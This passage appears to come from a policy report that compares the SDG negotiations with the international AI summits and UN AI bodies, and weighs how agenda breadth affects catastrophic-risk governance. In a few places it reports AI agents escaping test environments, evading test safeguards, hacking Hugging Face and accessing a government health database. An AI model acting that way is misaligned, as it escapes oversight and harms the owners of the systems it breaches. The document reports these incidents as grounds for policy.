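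### Who chose the new themes?

India openly wanted a different kind of summit. The New Delhi Declaration opens with a principle it translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and says that AI will fulfil its promise only if humanity shares the benefits. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that India "widened the lens" from the risks of advanced models to economic growth, inclusion and sustainability. The Paris statement shows that France had already moved away from those risks, although the magazine describes Paris, like the two earlier summits, as emphasising them.

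There is a good case for developing countries' priorities. A country with poor internet connections and few computers may reasonably care more about access to AI than about a model escaping control in California. Some of what such countries ask for is also a form of safety. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, cites World Bank figures that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

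Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has made the argument most directly. In the Chinese news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), she argues that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. For example, many models work worse, and can be less safe, in African languages and Caribbean creoles than in English, and a government without testers who speak those languages may never find out.

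Local testing and response teams can reduce the damage when a model gives dangerous answers or when criminals use one to attack a bank, but they would do much less to stop a developer abroad from losing control of a model. That depends on what a few companies and the countries that regulate them do. An agenda could therefore deal with inclusion properly and still leave out part of catastrophic risk.

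The summits' records suggest that the hosts widened the agenda without being forced to by greater openness. At Seoul, leaders from only ten countries and the EU, most of them rich, declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be linked goals. The same governments had backed the statement on testing at Bletchley. The agenda therefore first grew in one of the smallest groups of the series.

More participants did not mean weaker language on risk, either. The Seoul leaders' declaration describes no severe risk. The ministers' statement covers weapons and loss of oversight in detail, and more than twice as many countries supported it, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. This does not fit the common assumption that developing countries will trade away safety for access, though ministers may have had more room for detail than leaders did.

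France is another test case, because it set both a broad and a narrow agenda under the same president, Emmanuel Macron. In February 2025 it chose six priorities, and the final text barely covered the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2026 it invited governments and companies back to Paris to discuss little besides those dangers. Macron narrowed the agenda so easily that its earlier breadth cannot have been the inevitable result of consulting widely.

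But other governments also influence what a host chooses. India co-chaired the Paris summit and had earlier joined the Bletchley declaration, which already referred to the "development gap". Hosts also want a large turnout and a text that most guests will sign, so they have reason to anticipate what others would ask for. People outside the organising governments cannot easily tell how much India was following its own wishes and how much it was acting for countries that shared them.

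A change of government in Washington may also explain why risk disappeared. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration was hostile to much of what earlier summits had called AI safety. The United States rejected the Paris text, which says a little about safety, and endorsed the New Delhi text, which says nothing about it. With only four summits, it is hard to separate the effect of more themes from the effect of a new American government. Seoul is the only summit where the themes multiplied before that government changed, and the language on safety became stronger there.

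### The UN's own AI bodies

The UN's work on AI is more like the SDG process, since every member state can take part. In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. It included plans for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in which experts would assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, academics and campaigners would meet regularly. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their support for both.

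The General Assembly set up the two bodies in August 2025 and gave the Dialogue a wide remit. Its themes include safe and trustworthy AI, the shortage of AI capacity in developing countries, human rights and open-source models. The Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva over two days in July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) describes its central question as whether AI can benefit everyone safely and fairly without causing catastrophic harm. Safety had its own strand. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay, who helped lead that strand, presses governments to act on the results.

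Secretary-General António Guterres claims that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI (AllAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). That figure looks slightly too high, because 87 of the UN's 193 members had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration five months earlier, which leaves 106. Even so, the Dialogue clearly reached many governments that the summit series had not.

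Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the Dialogue would give every country a voice and the panel would give them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted governments to use both bodies to agree on common baselines and testing methods for frontier AI. Although the UN bodies have a wide membership, their most senior advocate has still put the risks of advanced AI first. It is not yet clear whether governments will do the same.

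### How catastrophic risk came back

Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's annual week of speeches in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. On 21 September, the prime minister of Norway and the president and prime minister of Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026).

They justified it by pointing to recent events. Capable AI systems had got round the safeguards in their tests, exploited software weaknesses and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Scientists and company executives were warning that development might outpace people's ability to manage the risks. These events and warnings probably explain the return of catastrophic risk better than any change in how governments organise their meetings.

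The appeal is more demanding than any of the summit declarations. It calls on companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks UN members to consider a new international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Governments had planned to have proposals on thresholds ready for the Paris summit in early 2025, and the appeal returned to the subject nineteen months after that deadline.

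Twenty countries, including Kenya and South Africa, and the European Commission backed the appeal at the start, and 32 states had signed by 20 November. The text commits them to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. The developing countries' concern therefore stayed in the document as a condition on how governments reduce the risk, without needing a theme of its own.

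Guterres made a similar appeal on 23 September, the day the Security Council discussed AI. He told competitors in the field that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

#### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the dangers of increasingly autonomous models, "including loss of control". The earlier work it lists as a basis includes the companies' Seoul commitments and the Norwegian-Finnish appeal, but not France's own summit of February 2025 or the New Delhi summit.

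Governments, researchers and companies committed to building a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format so that others can compare them. Developers promised to install mechanisms for shutting down models they control, even during training and internal use. The signatories also want faster warnings about serious incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for employees who report dangers.

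Much of this depends on later decisions. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so someone will have to judge when that is. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the text sets no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The Norwegian-Finnish appeal is stricter on testing, but no company had signed it when it came out. Getting OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to sign may have required softer wording, and in return the companies took on duties that governments cannot fulfil for them, such as the shutdown mechanisms.

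The first signatories were six countries and ten companies. The Dutch version, from a day later, lists nine companies and nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the call is open to new signatories, and Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by 23 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the outset, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. This group is far smaller than the one in New Delhi and lacks the two governments with the most influence over advanced AI.

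#### Talks between the United States and China

Those two governments have dealt with each other directly. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). They agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a formal "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

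Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. They also discussed tariffs, farm exports and oil shipments. Shortly before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, so cooperation on safety has not ended the two countries' rivalry over AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump still rejected global regulation of AI.

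The clearest result concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). The talks still matter for catastrophic risk because they include both leading AI powers, and no other forum that autumn brought both into a new agreement. They also show that having few participants does not guarantee precise results.

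#### The Secretary-General's proposal

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 delegates. At its close Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice.

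Before the summit, Gill had described the plan as neither a treaty nor regulation. Each country could use the framework to build its own AI safety system. That makes it easier for governments to accept, but it leaves open what would happen if a country with a leading AI company ignored it. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that Trump had gathered executives in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, so the American government already has an alternative it prefers.

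Even a summit named after safety had a broad agenda. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, because developing countries fear they will miss out on AI's benefits. The agenda did not include military uses. The summit closed with the Bridgetown Call to Action, which urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips and sought support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control.

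Finland's government was pleased with both halves. Its minister said the summit had heeded Finland and Norway's appeal, and the ministry's main message was about human-centred development and a fairer distribution of benefits (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, 2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued both that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" and that the Global South needed to adopt it faster.

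Mottley's own demands in Bridgetown were more about power than development. She wanted small states to be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and she thought a company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. Those demands would matter both to a government worried about catastrophic risk and to one worried about being left behind. They are also more concrete than anything in the New Delhi Declaration on either subject.

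Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to write the framework. Britain wants to take international AI standards to a different forum, the G20 group of large economies, in 2027 (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l'IA*, 2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, but either can block an agreement because the group works by consensus.

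## What lessons carry over to AI agendas, and which do not?

The SDG negotiations and the international AI meetings share the conditions that make an agenda grow: governments mostly work by consensus, their texts are not binding, and no one has lasting authority to exclude a subject. But far fewer governments and companies need to act on catastrophic AI risk than on poverty, and a partial agreement on it may achieve nothing. Catastrophic risk, the older priority, also nearly vanished from the agenda at the 2025 Paris summit, whereas the MDGs' subjects stayed on the SDG list alongside new ones. Because of these differences, some lessons from 2014 and 2015 apply to AI better than others.

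### Where the two cases are alike

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the closest match to the Open Working Group, because every government can take part. Joris de Mooij writes in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the openness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement harder, and that governments could easily get stuck at the "lowest common denominator". The first session led to an 18-page summary. At the second, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the co-chairs are to work towards common understandings on priority areas, so someone will have to choose those areas.

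AI summit hosts have more control over the agenda than the working group's co-chairs had, because hosts can leave a subject out. But their control lasts for one summit, and nobody can stop the next host from adding themes. Before the Paris summit, Velasco predicted in *The AI Summit Series* that leaders faced with several workstreams would either give each one little attention or neglect some altogether. She also expected promises on different subjects to accumulate until they became hard to track.

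Few writers on AI governance treat the SDGs as a warning. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the usual models for a world AI body were the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets aviation standards. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

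Writers who bring up the SDGs tend to treat them as a model. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) uses them to judge AI policies because few other lists of goals are so widely accepted across borders. *Hybrid global governance for responsible and inclusive Artificial Intelligence* proposes an eighteenth goal, for AI. Aspen Digital's *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact* (2025) recommends that the main work of the UN's scientific panel on AI be turning SDG indicators into measures of AI's effects. The panel would then work from the long list, and catastrophic AI risk, which no SDG target covers, would come second. Any lesson about the list's length has to come from the development record.

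### Where they differ

All the MDGs' subjects stayed on the longer list, and health kept its share of aid. Catastrophic risk came closer to being displaced at the Paris AI summit. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet report in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the organisers sidelined the scientists behind the international safety report and left no place in the programme for companies to follow up on the safety promises they had made in Seoul.

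The number of themes may have had little to do with why the Paris statement omitted existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted the statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the UN. The final text covers the environment and the UN but not existential risk, and the United States refused to sign it. The organisers' leaked draft had barely alluded to the aims of the Bletchley summit, and it is unclear whether American pressure had already shaped that draft. Either way, a limit on themes would not have guaranteed catastrophic risk a place, because France could have chosen access, jobs and innovation as its three themes.

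The two cases also differ in who has to act. Reducing child deaths requires action by health ministries in dozens of countries. According to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, only the United States and China can develop frontier models. A safety agreement therefore needs fewer participants, but each matters more. Kenya can vaccinate children even if Argentina rejects the SDGs, whereas an agreement on frontier AI without the United States or China would miss much of the danger.

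Blomquist and colleagues think a few powerful states might pay for safety out of self-interest, which would benefit everyone else. But they warn that competition between those states could undo the gain, and that calling safety everyone's responsibility must not excuse the leading developers from theirs. Dercon and O'Connell worried about similar blame-shifting under the SDGs.

Partial effort may also achieve less in AI negotiations than in development programmes. A vaccination programme that gets 43 per cent of the money it needs can still protect roughly 43 per cent of the children, but a safety agreement may not be divisible in this way. Suppose negotiators have 12 hours in total and need 4 to settle a text on any one theme. For safety, they must agree on what to test, who will test it and what happens when a model fails. If they split their time equally among seven themes, safety gets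 1.7 hours, which is 43 per cent of the time it needs, and they settle no text on it.

| Themes sharing 12 hours equally | Hours for each | Texts finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 0 |

In this invented example, safety loses nothing until the fourth theme is added, and then it loses everything. A host who had seen the agenda grow from one theme to three without harm to safety would have had no warning. Real officials do much of their negotiating before a summit, so the hours in the example stand for whatever is scarce, such as ministers' attention or the number of experts a government can send. Officials can also avoid this loss by dropping some themes early.

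Even if an agreement needs a minimum level of effort, safety may improve by degrees. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and good safeguards cut that to 1 per cent. Without safeguards, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 per cent. It falls to 14 per cent if four developers adopt safeguards and to 5 per cent if all five do, so most of the benefit comes without the fifth. But if the fifth gains a lead by refusing, and the others drop their safeguards to catch up, the risk returns to 41 per cent.

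AI agendas are also much easier to change. Governments fixed the SDGs for fifteen years, while each new AI summit host can set a new agenda. This reduces the lasting damage from a bad agenda, but it also leaves the priorities in a good one with little protection once the summit ends.

### Setting a limit before asking for ideas

In Rio, governments asked for a limited number of goals without saying how many, and later attempts to cut the list failed. One lesson is to set a maximum, and a rule for choosing subjects, before consulting anyone.

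Preparations for the next AI summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, show how lists tend to grow. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), by the conference organiser GenAI Zürich and the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, draws on 55 written submissions and a roundtable with 42 participants. It advises Switzerland to limit the agenda to a few workstreams and names five priorities: trusted infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy and adoption, human rights and humanitarian law, and help for smaller states. It then makes 15 recommendations, which also cover investment incentives and the future of professions such as law and finance.

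Catastrophic risk is not among the five, although many contributors wanted countries to make their safety evaluations compatible. The questions asked may have influenced this. A Swiss official began by asking which issues Switzerland was better suited to than others. That is a kind of selection rule, but it favours issues the host handles well over the most dangerous ones.

This was informal advice, and the Swiss government has announced only two priorities. According to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the priorities are seizing AI's opportunities for prosperity and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has left this framework open so that it can respond to new developments. Almost any subject fits under one heading or the other, just as several did under Goal 9, so limiting the number of headings would not by itself limit what negotiators have to discuss.

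The development record supports only part of this lesson. The officials who drew up the MDGs had a selection rule and produced a short list, so a rule can keep a list short if someone has the authority to apply it. There is much less evidence that a short list would have produced better results after 2015.

The best objection is that whoever writes the rule largely decides the outcome. The MDG drafters' preference for subjects with solid data would put AI harms that researchers can already measure, such as energy use, ahead of a catastrophe that has not happened. Velasco's rule is to give the summit series whatever no other major forum covers. Before Paris, that meant advanced AI. Since September 2026, governments have discussed the dangers of advanced AI in several other places, so the same rule might now give the series a different subject.

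### Ranking the subjects

Governments could accept a long agenda and rank its subjects. In 2015 many refused to rank the SDGs, then did so at home, usually putting poverty and growth first. An official ranking might therefore have changed little unless it gave priority to a subject that governments were inclined to neglect. Catastrophic AI risk may be such a subject, since most developing countries worry more about access to the technology, according to Transformer.

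Ranking also leaves the lower-ranked themes with too little time. If safety gets its 4 hours first, the other six themes share the remaining 8, or 1.3 hours each, and none of them results in a text. Governments that came for those themes would foresee this and might block the ranking. They may find it easier to accept taking the themes in turn. A summit series with room for three themes a year could cover all seven in three years, and nobody would have to call any of them unimportant.

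A queue works only if later hosts respect it. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) propose that three consecutive hosts agree on a shared plan and update it regularly. The European Union already coordinates its rotating presidency this way. However, individual hosts would have less freedom to respond to events.

That drawback is serious because a ranking can go out of date within months. Shortly before the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser, told Transformer that the risks were real but that "the worst has not come true". A ranking made then might have put catastrophic risk near the bottom. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that in July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform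 for sharing AI models. By September, the UN Secretary-General was calling runaway AI an existential threat.

People also disagree about the ranking in ways that no incident will settle. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a biased system has already been harmed, while the chance of a catastrophe is disputed. Governments would have to decide how much a small or uncertain chance of enormous harm should count against smaller harms happening now. Lomborg's economists at least had costs and death rates to work with when they ranked development targets.

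### Giving catastrophic risk its own forum

Catastrophic risk could have its own meeting instead of competing for time at a broad one. Velasco and her co-authors give the most detailed version of this idea, in which the summit series would have two tracks.

Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, defined as systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones of the day. Countries could qualify through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, pool of experts or regulations. The proposal lists 16 possible members: the United States, China, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada, the United Arab Emirates, the European Union and five of its member states. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers.

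Track 2 would bring in a wider group of countries to discuss how AI can serve the public. The host would set the Track 2 agenda, while Track 1 members would set their own agenda and choose future hosts. If governments wanted a political declaration, they would put most of their effort into Track 1.

In the invented example, a separate track helps most if it brings its own negotiators, because it then adds 4 hours to the original 12 instead of taking them from the other themes. A separate track may also allow franker talks. Speaking to Transformer, Velasco asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development.

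Under the plan, however, hosts would keep final authority over what their summits deliver, so a host that wanted to play down catastrophic risk, as France did in 2025, could still do so in the final documents. Governments have not adopted the plan. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in an update also called *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found that the series still had informal rules and host-driven agendas, and again argued for two tracks.

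#### Who would be left out

Critics could call Track 1 "a small club of rich countries", a phrase Velasco and her co-authors use when describing complaints about exclusive groups. Their list has no member from Africa or Latin America. It leaves out Kenya, which belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, and Brazil, which co-chaired New Delhi's working group on safe and trusted AI. It also leaves out Norway, which later launched, with Finland, the September 2026 appeal for control of frontier AI.

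The people left out would still bear the risk. An AI agent can enter a computer system in a country that had no part in building the agent. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia would have a seat in Track 1, but most countries in the same position would not. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in July that AI is too consequential for a few to shape (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). Artigas and Manyika (2024) argue that current policy discussions leave out too many countries.

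Excluding them could also make the talks worse informed. Rachel Adams, who runs a South African research centre on AI governance, told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not adequately included expertise from the Global South. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a session in which a speaker credited countries that don't control frontier AI with valuable work on the international safety report and on shared research priorities.

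But a large meeting does not guarantee them a voice either. The New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants and was the first that people could attend without an invitation. Yet Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, cite complaints that the organisers kept civil society out of the main discussions while the heads of large technology companies took part. A small track that published its membership criteria and reported to the UN could be more accountable than a large event whose organisers decide who speaks.

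The SDG talks suggest two further problems. Regions got around the 30-seat limit by sharing seats, and a group of 16 would face similar pressure from countries just outside it. Developing countries refused to leave finance to a separate conference, so they might be suspicious if access to AI became a Track 2 subject while the powerful states met in Track 1.

A separate forum need not be small. The UN climate convention, for example, is open to every country. It protected climate change's place in diplomacy but brought it little aid under the SDGs.

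A dedicated forum does not produce agreement by itself. On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States objected to international control, and a longer meeting would not have changed that.

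### Giving it money and measures

The development evidence supports dedicated funding more strongly than it supports the other three lessons. The main example is HIV, which had its own funders and targets and did well even on the long list, though the comparison with other subjects is rough.

There is also an economic reason to fund AI safety separately. Blomquist and colleagues point out that companies will tend to spend too little on precautions, because they bear the cost while much of the benefit goes to others. Governments could pay for independent testing, research that any developer can use, or testers in countries that have none. But the comparison with HIV is imperfect. A clinic without drugs needs money, whereas a rich AI company may have the money for safeguards and still worry about losing time to a rival, a worry that public funding would not remove.

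Measures have already made the Seoul promises easier to check. After the Paris summit deadline, a civil society tracker cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) found that six of the sixteen companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI promises to track commitments from past and future summits, though the New Delhi text contains little that can be checked.

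The main objection is that a measure can replace the aim it stands for. Fukuda-Parr found that the MDGs had reduced reproductive health to a medical objective. An AI company could publish every document it had promised and still release a dangerous model, and the tracker would count it as a success. People can count child deaths every year, but several years without an AI catastrophe may reflect good safeguards or only luck. Governments would need several indirect measures, such as how often models escape test environments or how many serious incidents companies report. Even these can mislead, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more.

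Money and measures for safety could also draw effort away from subjects that have neither, as the reward for vaccination did in the earlier health ministry example. People who put catastrophic risk first may accept this, but governments with other priorities have reason to ask for funding and measures for those too.

### What a broad agenda can bring

A priority subject may need other subjects on the agenda to attract enough governments, but all four lessons assume that it benefits when other subjects take up less room. Suppose a safety text matters only if ten governments sign it. Only four would come to a meeting about safety alone, too few for the text to matter, but the other six would come if access to AI were also on the agenda. With these two themes, each gets 6 of the meeting's 12 hours, more than the 4 needed to finish a text, and all ten governments can sign both texts. With seven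 themes, all ten governments still come, but each theme gets less than 2 hours and no text is finished.

Campos and Touzet cite a Cold War example, a 1955 conference in Geneva where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian uses of nuclear power. They say this exchange drew attention to nuclear safety and led to an international forum where governments could also discuss the dangers. Experts who had come to discuss the benefits helped make talks on civilian and military risks productive.

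Breadth may also help an agenda to last. The narrow focus of the Bletchley summit was gone 15 months later. The SDGs, by contrast, gave almost every government something it wanted, and they kept the support of more than 170 countries after the United States rejected them. That support has done little to speed up progress, but a forum still exists. An expert on international governance made a similar case to Transformer for keeping the AI summits going even when they achieve little, because if something bad happened in 2029 and governments wanted to respond together, they would be grateful to have a summit series.

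The New Delhi summit shows the limits of this argument. It won many more signatures but dropped the risk that had prompted the series of summits. Extra themes help only if the priority subject is still on the agenda when the new participants join. The Norwegian-Finnish appeal did this by adding fair access while keeping its safety demands.

Offering access in return for support on safety is also risky. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work advances AI's capabilities or depends on them, so sharing it could spread abilities with military uses. The risk would depend on the terms. Help with testing models in African languages would probably spread little that is dangerous, while unrestricted access to the most capable models could add to the risk that the agreement was meant to reduce.
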